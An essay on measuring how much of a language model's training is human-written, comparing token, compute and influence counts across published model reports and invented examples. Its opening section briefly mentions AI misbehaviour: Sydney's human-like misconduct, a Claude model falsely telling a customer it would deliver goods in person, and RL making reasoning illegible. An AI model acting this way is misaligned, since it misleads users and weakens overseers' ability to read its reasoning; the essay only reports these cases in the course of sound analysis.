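# Counting tokens, compute or influence when measuring the human share of a model's training

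## What the human share of training is meant to show

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, and for years they did this almost entirely by having the model predict the next token of human-written text. Training a model to reproduce examples is called imitation learning. According to Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), progress from 2018 to 2023 came mainly from scaling up this kind of prediction. Since then, developers have added large amounts of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates its own attempts at a task and a reward determines how training adjusts the parameters.

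The human share of a model's training is the fraction of that training one can credit to human-written material. For the same model, this fraction differs depending on which total one divides by: the tokens the model trained on, the computation used in training, or the influence of the training material on what the finished model does.

People want to know the human share because they expect the two kinds of training to affect a model differently. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argue that a model has to represent what people believe and want in order to predict the next line of a novel or a forum thread. Training by imitation therefore teaches it to simulate many human-like characters, or personas. Later training, they say, mostly selects one of these, the helpful assistant, and refines it.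 Some of their evidence is odd behavior that is hard to explain as the result of anything a developer rewarded. For example, a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. If they are right, dangerous behavior in such a model should also reflect familiar human traits, such as ambition, paranoia and resentment, and auditors can use human writing about those traits to search for them inside the model.

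RL carries no such guarantee. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) expects imitation to yield models that "follow the human distribution of outputs", including its faults, while RL reinforces whatever raises the score. He illustrates the human faults with Sydney, Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which he says was trained without any RL and misbehaved in a recognizably human way. The opposite extreme is a network that learns chess or Go from random parameters without any human games. Marks and his colleagues accept that any goal-directedness in such a network cannot come from a human persona.

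Besides character, the human share is meant to indicate whether a model's reasoning will stay readable and where the model will be competent. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Byrnes credits imitation for keeping it readable. The reward usually depends on the final answer alone, so RL does nothing to keep the reasoning legible. *How does reinforcement learning affect models* uses the same point to argue against the persona account. If RL only chose among human-like characters, the reasoning should stay human-like under heavy RL, and sometimes it does not. Imitation should make a model competent at tasks where people have left plenty of writing to learn from, and RL at tasks where a program can check the result, which may include some that no person has managed.

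A falling human share therefore looks like a natural, observable sign that frontier AI development is leaving imitation learning, and several people have come close to proposing it as one. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent RL researchers, welcome the change in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They predict that experience, meaning data a system generates by interacting with its environment, will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems". They also sketch a chart of AI's recent history whose vertical axis is the proportion of the field's effort and computation that goes to RL. They do not mention that their prediction is about the amount of data, whereas their chart shows effort and compute. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The persona selection model* is more worried, recalling that in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, RL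 begins to change the models' character as it "comes to eclipse the amount of compute spent on pretraining", the long first stage of next-token prediction.

No one knows how far the share would have to fall before anything changed. Byrnes thinks RL dilutes whatever niceness a model gets from imitation, but says he does not know how fast. Marks and his colleagues expect that much larger amounts of later training could weaken the persona account. They say that later training did grow this way in 2025 and that they noticed no weakening, but this is an impression and they offer no measurement. A commenter on an earlier Byrnes post, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, suggests that RL on top of a human-imitating base might produce very capable systems that still have human-like goals. In that case the human share could fall a long way without the model losing those goals.

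### Who writes the text at each stage

Developers train a current model in stages, and the authors change from one stage to the next.

Pretraining uses trillions of tokens from web pages, books, news, computer code and forum threads. Most of the authors were people writing for some other purpose, but developers increasingly have a model rewrite the documents first. *Synthetic pretraining*, a post on the blog Vintage Data, describes one such method from Meta called REWIRE, which is based on the hypothesis that many web documents contain useful content but are too incoherent to learn from. The facts in a rewritten page come from a person, while the sentences come from a model. Text that a model wrote or rewrote is called synthetic data, and its share of training sets varies widely.

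Mid-training is a shorter run of next-token prediction on selected data. According to Vintage Data, it began as filtering for quality, then moved on to reformatting, which led easily to rewriting. Developers can also use it to add text that the web lacks. Anthropic has trained models at this stage on material depicting AI systems that behave admirably, to offset the many villainous machines in fiction.

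Everything after that is post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The model again predicts text, but the text is now example requests with good answers. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* gives the textbook version, in which human annotators write the answers. In practice, people never wrote enough instructions and sample conversations, so developers were filling the gap with generated ones well before synthetic data spread to pretraining. They may also fine-tune on reasoning that another model produced, which is called distillation. Someone counting tokens by training method would count distillation as imitation, because the model being trained is only imitating text, but Byrnes would count it as RL if the other model's reasoning came from RL.

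Reinforcement learning comes last and takes two main forms. In RL from human feedback, according to the RLHF Book, developers collect people's preferences among responses, fit a reward model to those preferences, and use its scores to train the original model. Former staff of the data company Scale AI, writing in IEEE Spectrum, describe crowd workers grading the responses. These people supply judgment and may write hardly any text. In RL from verifiable rewards, a program issues the reward by running the code the model wrote or comparing the model's answer with a known one.

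### Mixed authorship in reinforcement learning

RL can include human work as well as machine output. An RL task has several components: a prompt that sets the problem, often a reference answer, the rollout (one full attempt by the model, from prompt to final answer or action) and a grader. The model always produces the rollout, which is usually by far the longest component. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, produced chains of reasoning up to 32,000 tokens long. The other components can come from people or machines. A mathematician may have written the problem and its answer for a competition. The grader may be code, a person, a reward model fitted to people's preferences, or a language model following a rubric that a person wrote.

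The programming tasks for MiniMax M2.1, another Chinese model, show how hard it is to separate human from model contributions. Vintage Data quotes the developer's account of a pipeline that collects issues and proposed fixes from GitHub, a site for sharing and discussing code. Models then rate how hard each task is, make the easy ones harder, and analyze failed attempts to generate further training data. A person reported the original bug, but once a model has rewritten the task to be more difficult, both are its authors, and there is no rule for dividing the credit between them.

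Human help can also leave no trace in the tokens. One commenter on Byrnes's post guesses that AI companies privately have people feed a struggling model corrections and hints until it solves a problem, then train on the transcript with the hints deleted. If they do, the model wrote every token left in the transcript, even though a person helped it reach the solution.

A small human contribution can start a much larger machine one. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. People therefore wrote about one proof in a thousand, but their share of the credit may differ because the program built on their proofs. Silver and Sutton also note that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience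 and people are part of that experience. They would count a user's report that a cake tasted good as a signal from the environment, but an expert's opinion of the recipe before anyone bakes it as human prejudgment.

### An invented model with three human shares

A hypothetical example shows how much the counts can differ. A developer pretrains a model with N parameters on 9 trillion tokens of human text and 1 trillion synthetic tokens. In RL, the model then generates 5 trillion tokens of rollouts, and the developer trains it on all of them once.

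Converting tokens to compute requires an estimate of the compute used per token, usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of parameters. Training on a token takes about 6N FLOP, with 2N for the same forward pass and 4N for a backward pass that computes how each parameter should change. These rules of thumb leave out the part of the compute that grows with the length of the text, which matters for long rollouts. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should count only the active ones.

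Human text already exists, so the developer uses compute only to train on it, at 6N FLOP per token. A rollout token takes 2N to generate and 6N to train on, or 8N in all. Pretraining therefore takes 10 trillion times 6N, or 60N trillion FLOP, of which the human text accounts for 54N trillion. RL takes 5 trillion times 8N, or 40N trillion.

| Denominator | Human part | Total | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
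| Pretraining tokens | 9 trillion | 10 trillion | 90% |
| All trained tokens | 9 trillion | 15 trillion | 60% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 54N trillion | 100N trillion | 54% |

All three figures are correct, but they respond differently to change, and for a signpost that matters more than the level. If the developer doubles the RL to 10 trillion rollout tokens, the human share of all trained tokens drops to 45% and the human share of compute to about 39%. The human share of pretraining tokens stays at 90% however much RL the developer adds, so anyone watching only that figure would miss the shift.

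The shares also depend on decisions about authorship. If the synthetic trillion tokens are reworded human documents and one credits them to the original writers, the three figures become 100%, 67% and 60%. If one instead adds the compute used to generate those tokens to the model's total, at 2N per token for a generating model of the same size, the compute share falls from 54% to about 53%. The human prompts in RL barely affect any of these figures, because they are short and developers usually train on the rollout, not the prompt.

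Influence, by contrast, is how much a given behavior would change if the developer removed part of the training data and trained the model again. Suppose the invented model reruns the tests before reporting that it has fixed a bug, and answers 1648 when asked what year the Peace of Westphalia was signed. If the developer retrains it without RL and it stops rerunning the tests but still answers 1648, then by this test the habit depends wholly on RL and the answer doesn't depend on it at all. To calculate a single influence share for the entire model, somebody would have to choose a list of behaviors and a weight for each one.

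A model retrained with the RL but without any human text would almost certainly also lack the habit of rerunning tests, because the RL would have had to start from a model that could not write code. Since removing either ingredient removes the behavior, each can be credited with all of it, and the two shares add up to 200%. Token and compute shares always add up to 100% because they divide a fixed total, which is much of their appeal, but a behavior that needs both ingredients can't be divided that way.

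The right denominator for the signpost depends on four questions that arithmetic can't settle. The first is who counts as the author of a page that a model reworded. The second is whether a model learns as much from a FLOP spent on RL as from one spent on pretraining. Ord argues that RL offers far less to learn from, in which case compute overstates how far a model has moved from its human sources. The third is whether a small body of data, human or synthetic, can determine how a model behaves across the board, which would make the data's size a poor guide to its importance. The fourth is whether RL creates new behavior or mostly selects from behavior the model had already learned by imitation. If it mostly selects, most of a model's training compute could go to RL and the model could still be largely human in character.

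## Counting tokens

When developers describe a training set, they usually give its size in tokens and the percentage that came from each source. Anyone who decides which sources count as human can then calculate the human share by tokens from these figures. This practice implies that tokens are the right denominator. Few people argue for that outright, but there is a good case for it.

In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to each token given all the tokens before it, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the logarithm of that probability, summed over every token of every document. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) gives the objective in this form. Each token adds its own term to the sum and so makes a small correction to the model, which means that counting tokens counts these corrections.

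Most of a model's knowledge also comes from pretraining. In *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, a lecture at Berkeley, Tramel (2026) says that the web already contains the knowledge, including the rare facts, and that pretraining determines what later training can build on. Tramel, who works on synthetic data at NVIDIA, cites an experiment in which Akter and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, a fifth of which were reasoning data. Before post-training, the model scored about 50% on coding, against 41% for a model trained without that data. After RL the gap was wider, at 32% against 13% on the LiveCodeBench benchmark. This is good evidence for counting pretraining but weaker evidence for counting by volume, since a fifth of the tokens made the difference.

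Developers can also check a token count. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (Poolside, 2026) describes a record-keeping system that traces any token in a training file back through filtering and rewriting to its source document. A developer with records like these can report the human share without estimating it, as long as everyone agrees on what to count.

### Choices hidden in the count

A developer can count each document once, or once for every pass the model makes over it. Poolside drew on a pool of about 27 trillion unique tokens and trained both of its Laguna models on more than 30 trillion. Repetition is concentrated in the best text. According to Yang and colleagues, a model may train on high-quality documents as many as 30 times and lower-quality ones only once. They also cite a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, which found that a model learns almost as much from up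 to four passes over the same text as from fresh text, and that the returns fall quickly after about 40 passes. A human-written page that the model trains on 20 times should therefore count for more than one page and less than 20.

Rewriting complicates the count further. Poolside found that it had repeated small, high-quality datasets too often when training its first model, Laguna M.1. For its second, Laguna XS.2, it reduced the repetition by adding rephrased versions. If a developer replaces the tenth repetition of a textbook with a paraphrase, the human share of consumed tokens falls, although the model is still learning the same facts from the same author.

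The count can cover pretraining alone or every stage, and the stages overlap. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on one of NVIDIA's open models, lists synthetic data in the style of supervised fine-tuning among the pretraining categories. Outsiders usually can't add up all the stages. In the model card for its newer Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, NVIDIA (2026) marks the size of many post-training datasets "Undisclosed" and gives others as numbers without units, such as 2,085,600, which look like counts of examples rather than tokens.

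Counting documents gives a different human share than counting tokens whenever human and machine documents differ in length. A corpus with one human article of 9,000 tokens and nine machine-written pages of 1,000 tokens each is 10% human by documents and 50% human by tokens.

A published percentage of tokens may be planned rather than measured. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an extra run of 100 billion tokens, with 10% allotted to a mixture of synthetic and natural text in Indian languages. Such figures in the report are configured sampling allocations, not measured totals or counts of unique tokens. The total for the same text also varies with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another open model, gives a total of 12.5 trillion tokens as measured with Motif's own tokenizer. Some tokens are also not used for learning,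 such as the padding that made up about 5% of the tokens in Laguna M.1's training, which the developer excluded from the loss.

### Whose text is a paraphrase?

*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) distinguishes two ways to make synthetic text. A developer can prompt a large model to write textbooks or stories from what it learned in training, or have a smaller model rephrase existing documents. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, says rephrasing had become the dominant method by 2025.

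In Tramel's example, the source sentence says that California generated about 285 TWh of electricity in 2019, nearly one-fifth of it from solar. The rephrased version says that the state's grid produced roughly 285 terawatt-hours that year, and that solar supplied close to 20%. The new sentence counts as synthetic if we class text by who wrote the words, but as human if we class it by where the content came from.

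The best evidence on what rephrasing keeps and loses comes from Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*. They varied the rewriting prompt, the rewriting model and the source text. For each combination they trained a new model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, on about 21 billion tokens, normally half rephrased text and half original web text. They then averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on DCLM, the best ordinary web dataset, gave a score of 13.8. Most existing rewriting prompts did not beat that, but four new ones did: turning pages into math problems (15.3), tables (14.8), lists of questions and answers (14.5) or tutorials (14.3).

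They also varied the synthetic fraction from 10% to 90%. Every mix beat the web baseline. The best mixes, at 16.8, were 60% to 80% synthetic, so humans wrote only 20% to 40% of their words. Tramel reports that Kang and colleagues, after training more than 1,000 models, instead recommended one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text.

One result supports crediting rephrased text to its human source. The standard test model performed slightly better when trained on text from a rewriting model with 1 billion parameters than on text from one with 27 billion (15.3 against 14.8). If the rewriting models supplied much knowledge of their own, the larger one should have helped more. DatologyAI likewise found little benefit from increasing the rewriting model's size beyond 3 billion parameters.

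However, when Niklaus and colleagues trained on rephrased text alone, their models scored lower than with the half-and-half mix for all four formats. With tutorials, the score fell from 14.3 to 12.3. The drop was mainly on tests of everyday language and common sense, and adding original web text restored those scores, so rewriting seems to remove something that the original pages contain. The models were small, the benchmarks were all in English, and part of the gain on other tests may come from rewritten text that resembles exam questions. Still, a paraphrase seems to replace its source better for teaching facts than for teaching the rest of what models learn from people's writing.

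Crediting the source also becomes less plausible as the model adds more. The math prompt asks for a word problem with a worked solution, and no person wrote that solution. NVIDIA lists 40 billion tokens that DeepSeek-R1 produced from problems on a competition-mathematics website. People wrote the problems, but the answers come from a model that learned to reason through RL. Calling all 40 billion tokens human because people wrote the problems would hide the change that the signpost is supposed to detect.

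NVIDIA's model card appears to list about 560 billion tokens as web text in one table and as synthetic text in another. The first table describes 427.9 billion tokens of code as extracted from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by a pipeline that includes a language model. The second has an entry of exactly the same size called "Synthetic Common Crawl Code from phi-4". Similarly, a mathematics dataset of 133.3 billion tokens in the first table is almost the same size as two synthetic entries in the second combined, which have 52.3 and 80.9 billion tokens. These matching sizes suggest that the two tables describe the same data.

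### Text from a model that read only human writing

Yang and colleagues' Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining is the hardest case to classify because its generator learns only from the human documents in the training set. Most generators have already learned from other data and from human feedback.

The method first searches the corpus for pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and code that implements it. It then takes a model pretrained on that corpus and trains it further to produce the second document of a pair from the first, by maximizing the sum of log p(d₂ | d₁) over the pairs. Next, it feeds the model documents drawn at random from the corpus and collects the new documents the model writes. A fresh model then trains on the human and synthetic documents together.

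Yang and colleagues explain the benefit in terms of hidden concepts. If two documents share a concept c, predicting one from the other means inferring c from d₁ and then writing a new document about it:

p(d₂ | d₁) = ∫ p(d₂ | c) p(c | d₁) dc

Ordinary pretraining treats documents as independent and misses these relations. In the experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the combined text gained 42% of the improvement in question-answering accuracy that 20 times more unique human text would have brought. In a larger experiment the figure was 48%, but the comparison model had only about ten times more unique text.

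On this account, one could credit people with everything in the synthetic documents, since all of it comes from human writing, if only from patterns across many pages. But the generator also writes things that no person said. A human forum post about coffee in San Diego calls Caffe Calabria by far the best and complains that Café Lestat wastes good beans on average baristas. A synthetic version calls Café Lestat a stand-out and its baristas amazing. In the smaller experiment, automated checks found factual errors in 15.1% of synthetic documents, compared with 1.8% of real ones. In the larger experiment, the synthetic figure fell to 8.7%.

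The choice of class changes the human share more here than in any other documented case. The smaller experiment had 10 billion unique human tokens, which the model read 12.5 times, and 75 billion synthetic tokens, which it read once. The larger had 50 billion and 125 billion in a run of 1 trillion. The shares follow by division:

| Rule for the human share | 200-billion-token run | 1-trillion-token run |
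|---|---|---|
| Human-written words, unique tokens | 12% | 29% |
| Human-written words, consumed tokens | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Any text derived only from the human corpus | 100% | 100% |

Readers can learn very little from any one of these figures without knowing the rule used to count the tokens. The most useful practice would be to publish one figure for tokens that people wrote and another that also includes tokens a model rewrote from a human source, and to list text like this separately.

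### Published synthetic shares

Tramel calls Microsoft's Phi models the first serious attempts at synthetic pretraining. He estimates that about 40% of the training tokens for Phi-4, in 2024, were synthetic, or about 400 billion tokens. Those figures are consistent with a training run of 1 trillion tokens that used the synthetic text once. In a run of 10 trillion, Microsoft would have had to repeat the synthetic text ten times to reach 40%, and the synthetic share of unique tokens could be very different. Nemotron-CC, a dataset that NVIDIA released the same year, held 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens out of 6.3 trillion, or 30%.

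Several open models from 2026 come with partial figures. Besides the documents already mentioned, the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose pretraining data came from DatologyAI, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a larger model in the same family as Nemotron 3 Nano.

| Model | Date | Published figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | February 2026 | Over 8 trillion synthetic tokens generated, for data mixes of 10 and 20 trillion | *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* |
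| Laguna XS.2 | May 2026 | About 13% of the pretraining mix synthetic | Poolside |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | Filtered and synthetic web pages together: about 49% of tokens in the first phase, 38% in the second | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | About 70% of 12.5 trillion tokens reused from NVIDIA's datasets | *Motif 3* |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | August 2026 | Over 20 trillion tokens; a long list of synthetic datasets, many without sizes | NVIDIA |

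Only the Laguna figure is the synthetic share of a training mix. Thirteen percent of 30 trillion is about 3.9 trillion tokens, a little less than the 4.4 trillion that Poolside generated. The Trinity figure is for text generated, and a developer may discard some of that text or use some of it twice. If all of it went into the larger mix once, the synthetic share would be about 40%. Roughly 6.5 trillion of the generated tokens are rephrased web pages, so the share depends heavily on whether paraphrases count as synthetic.

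The figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra combines original and rewritten pages, so the synthetic share can't be determined from it alone. Motif 3 has the same problem, because 70% of its data comes from NVIDIA's collections and its human share depends on how much of that text a model wrote. The mix also changed during training, with mostly general text early on and a growing proportion of synthetic questions and answers later.

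The synthetic datasets with disclosed token counts for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning add up to about 1.6 trillion tokens, which is 8% of the 20 trillion tokens consumed in training. This percentage compares unique tokens with consumed ones. The true synthetic share is probably higher, because the 1.6 trillion excludes every dataset of undisclosed size and is less than the 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens in the original Nemotron-CC alone.

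The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese open model from 2025, have described rephrasing training text but have not said what share of the tokens was rephrased. According to Tramel, they found that training once on each of ten rephrasings worked at least as well as training ten times on one. DatologyAI says the developers of Kimi K2 and two closed models, Grok and GPT-5, report substantial use of rephrasing or meaningful gains from it, but it gives no percentage for any of them. System cards, the safety documents that developers of closed models publish with a new model, typically name the kinds of data in a short paragraph and give no token counts.

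The EU's AI Act requires a little more disclosure. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, for which the European Commission issued a template in July 2025. The template covers the overall size of the data in broad bands, whether the provider used synthetic data, and which models generated it, but not what fraction of the tokens was synthetic.

### Machine-written pages in web crawls

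All these figures include ordinary web pages as human text, which is less and less accurate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026, and estimates that about 24% of pages in the latest snapshot contained AI-generated or AI-edited text (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. It was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English, and 30% on .com sites against about 6% on .edu and .gov sites.

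An estimate like this depends on how often the detectors are wrong. The share of pages that a detector flags is

flagged = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate,

where p is the true share of machine-written pages and sensitivity is the fraction of them that the detector catches. Take an invented detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If 2% of pages are machine-written, it flags 6.5%, more than three times too many. If half are, it flags 42.5%, which is too few. Anyone who reports raw flags will therefore get the trend wrong as well as the level.

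Visokay and colleagues used two detectors. Open Pangram, a classifier trained on labeled examples, scored every page. Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is under two language models, scored only the English pages because it detected only 15% of machine-written text in other languages. Open Pangram wrongly flagged fewer human-written pages than Binoculars on .gov and .edu sites, but more on .com sites. To correct for such differences, the researchers estimated false-positive rates from crawls made before 2022, when very little machine-written text was online, and sensitivity from four labeled benchmarks. They let both rates vary by language, and let the false-positive rate also vary by page length and type of site.

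The correction is probably incomplete. The model's estimate of the machine-written share for 2019 is still between 0.8% and 4.9% of pages, depending on how well connected the site is, and hardly any of those pages can have been machine-written. An error of that size matters little for the 24% estimate, but it would matter for the 6% estimate for government and university sites.

The figure for August 2026 doesn't carry over directly to training data because it counts pages rather than tokens, and a page that AI only edited counts in full. Developers also train on many years of crawls. The main English crawl behind Nemotron 3.5 Lightning runs from 2013 to early 2025. The growth rates imply that the machine-written share was about 11% in January 2025 and close to zero in the older snapshots. Filtering could move the share in either direction. Poolside discards about a quarter of its web samples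 and favors pages with dense, educational content. This may remove many small commercial sites where machine writing is common, but it could also favor tidy machine prose over rambling forum posts.

The error from counting machine-written text as human can be as large as the differences between models. If a tenth of the text that Laguna XS.2's developer classes as non-synthetic were machine-written, the human share of its pretraining mix would be about 78% instead of 87%.

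### What tokens indicate for 2026

If text is credited to whoever wrote the words, people still wrote most of the pretraining text in the two 2026 models whose figures allow an estimate. The human share is about 87% for Laguna XS.2, and about 60% for Trinity Large if all its synthetic text went into the larger mix once. Subtracting machine-written web pages would lower both numbers. Crediting rephrased web pages to their original authors would raise the Trinity figure above 90%.

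These figures show no downward trend. Phi-4 was about 40% synthetic in 2024 and Laguna XS.2 about 13% in 2026. The difference reflects the two developers' choices about data, not a move back toward imitation in AI development, and both models were learning to predict text. The synthetic share of pretraining can change without any change in the amount of RL. Conversely, the invented model's share stayed at 10% when the developer doubled its RL.

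An all-stages count would reflect that change, but it needs the number of rollout tokens in RL, which none of the 2026 figures above includes. Most also omit the number of passes over each source, the proportion of synthetic text with a human original, and the amount of machine writing left in the web data after filtering. For closed models, outsiders don't even know the split between human and synthetic text.

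## Counting compute

Doubling the RL in the invented model lowered its human share of compute but not its human share of pretraining tokens. Compute reflects this kind of change because every stage of training uses it and it can all be added up in a single unit. Even a token count that covers every stage can miss part of the RL, because the model may generate many rollouts that the developer then discards. Generating these rollouts uses compute, but they never become training tokens.

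Compute also indicates what a developer is trying to do. Chips are scarce and expensive, so a company that gives half of its chips to RL has passed up a larger pretraining run, presumably for a reason. Spending on chips also appears in company accounts, which outsiders can use when a developer publishes nothing about its data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute as the main yardstick because it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily.

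The human share of compute still depends on who wrote the pretraining text, so counting compute does not settle the disputes over paraphrases. People who count compute usually report the share that went to RL and treat the rest as imitation. The rest is an upper limit on the human share, because some of the imitated text was synthetic.

### Steps, FLOP, chip-hours and money

An optimizer step is one adjustment of the parameters, calculated from a batch of tokens. RL researchers often give the length of a run in steps. Suppose the invented model's pretraining uses 20 million tokens per step and its RL uses 100 million. Pretraining then takes 500,000 steps and RL takes 50,000. If RL instead uses 5 million tokens per step, it takes a million steps, and the human share of steps drops from 82% to 30% even though the model has trained on the same tokens. Step counts are therefore useful mainly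 for comparing runs with the same batch size.

Counting the FLOP in gradient updates, at 6N per trained token, leaves out the compute used to generate rollouts. For a single model, this method gives the same shares as counting trained tokens.

Anyone who counts generation, at 2N FLOP per token, has to decide whether to include rollouts that the developer never trains on. Many RL methods have the model attempt each task several times and reinforce the attempts that did better than the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is no difference to learn from, and the developer can drop the group. Suppose the invented model generates 15 trillion rollout tokens and the developer trains on 5 trillion of them. Counting all 15 trillion raises the compute for generation from 10N trillion to 30N trillion FLOP and lowers the human share from 54% to 45%.

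Chip-hours measure how long the developer occupied the hardware. To convert them to FLOP, one multiplies the number of chips by the time in seconds, the chip's peak speed and its utilization, which is the fraction of peak speed that the run reaches. Utilization is lower for generation than for training, where the text already exists and a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. During generation, the model has to finish each token before starting the next, and the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. Chips may also sit idle until the longest rollout finishes, or while a program tests the code the model wrote.

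In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. For RL, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. If we take the geometric mean of each range, a FLOP of RL occupies a chip about 2.3 times as long as a FLOP of pretraining using the main text's figures, and about 7 times as long using the appendix's.

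A developer can also reduce its chip-hours without reducing its FLOP by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. Denain and Wu put the peak speed of NVIDIA's H800 chip at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,513 trillion in 8-bit, but the European Commission counts every operation the same, whatever its precision.

The cost of compute is the number of chip-hours multiplied by a price per chip-hour, which varies. Denain and Wu allow for prices from $1.50 to $3.00. A budget can also include costs unrelated to chips, such as paying people to write RL tasks.

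The table applies these rules to the invented model. Wherever discarded rollouts count, it uses 15 trillion as the number of rollout tokens generated. The chip-hour figures assume 30% utilization in training and 5% in generation. The last row assumes that the developer generates rollouts on equally fast chips at half the rent.

| Rule | Human share |
|---|---|
| Optimizer steps, large RL batches | 82% |
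| Optimizer steps, small RL batches | 30% |
| FLOP in gradient updates | 60% |
| FLOP including generation of the rollouts used | 54% |
| FLOP including discarded rollouts | 45% |
| Chip-hours including discarded rollouts | 20% |
| Rent including discarded rollouts | 30% |

FLOP including discarded rollouts seems the best of these measures for a signpost. It covers all the computation that went into RL and does not change when a developer rents cheaper chips or uses them more fully. Chip-hours are better for measuring how much of a company's hardware RL occupies.

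### Synthetic data and borrowed models

Anyone who counts the compute used to generate rollouts should also count the compute used to generate synthetic text. In both cases a model generates text that a developer then trains on, and generating it doesn't change any parameters. A synthetic dataset, however, can be used to train a dozen models, so each model should be assigned only part of the compute used to generate the dataset.

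The European Commission has the most detailed public rules on counting training compute, and they depend on the purpose of the count. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Toward this threshold, providers must count the compute used to generate any synthetic data that is not public, including samples they rejected. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, which presumably excludes generating synthetic text.

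Discarded samples can matter here as much as they do in RL. If the invented model's developer used a model of the same size to generate 10 trillion synthetic tokens and kept the best trillion, that would add 20N trillion FLOP and lower the human share from 45% to 39%.

The exemption for public data makes sense for a regulator, since a provider may be unable to tell synthetic pages from others, but it has an odd effect on the human share. Most of Motif 3's pretraining data came from collections that NVIDIA had released, and under the Commission's rule the model's developer would count none of the compute that NVIDIA used to rewrite web pages.

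Providers may also leave out the compute used to train reward models and any parent model used for distillation. A distilled model can therefore have almost no RL compute of its own, however much RL its parent went through.

### Published figures for RL

Post-training used to take very little compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for all of post-training, including RL. At the report's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, post-training cost about $10,000 out of $5.6 million, or 0.2%. Part of that post-training distilled reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and the 5,000 hours presumably exclude R1's own RL.

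When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, it said that it had pushed RL by "an additional order of magnitude" in training compute (OpenAI, 2025). It did not name the model it was comparing o3 with, though this was presumably o1, its previous reasoning model. It also did not give RL's share of total training compute, which depends on how much RL used before the increase. A tenfold increase would bring RL to 9% of the total if it had previously used 1% as much compute as pretraining, and to half if it had used 10% as much.

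xAI's *Grok 4* (July 2025) announced RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. This may mean that RL took as much compute as pretraining, or only that it ran on a pretraining-sized cluster, perhaps for a shorter time. Even if the two stages were equal, xAI may have been counting chip-hours rather than FLOP. In that case, Denain and Wu's utilization figures would put RL at about 30% of the FLOP, or 12% with the lower figures in their appendix.

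xAI's comparisons with other models do not settle the matter. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports the company as saying that Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. According to R&D World, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times as much as any rival model, and Elon Musk said that training as a whole had grown tenfold since Grok 3. If Grok 3's training was nearly all pretraining and Grok 4 had no more of it, Musk's figure would put RL at about 90% of the total. The published statements therefore fit anything from a small minority of the compute to almost all of it.

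Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, has been more specific. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) describes a coding model that Cursor built by scaling RL "20x further" on the same pretrained model as its predecessor, Composer 1. Post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model, which Cursor did not name, so post-training was over half the total. If post-training was nearly all RL and only just exceeded pretraining, then RL for Composer 1 used about 5% as much compute as pretraining, and RL's share of the total rose from about 5% to about 50% in a few months.

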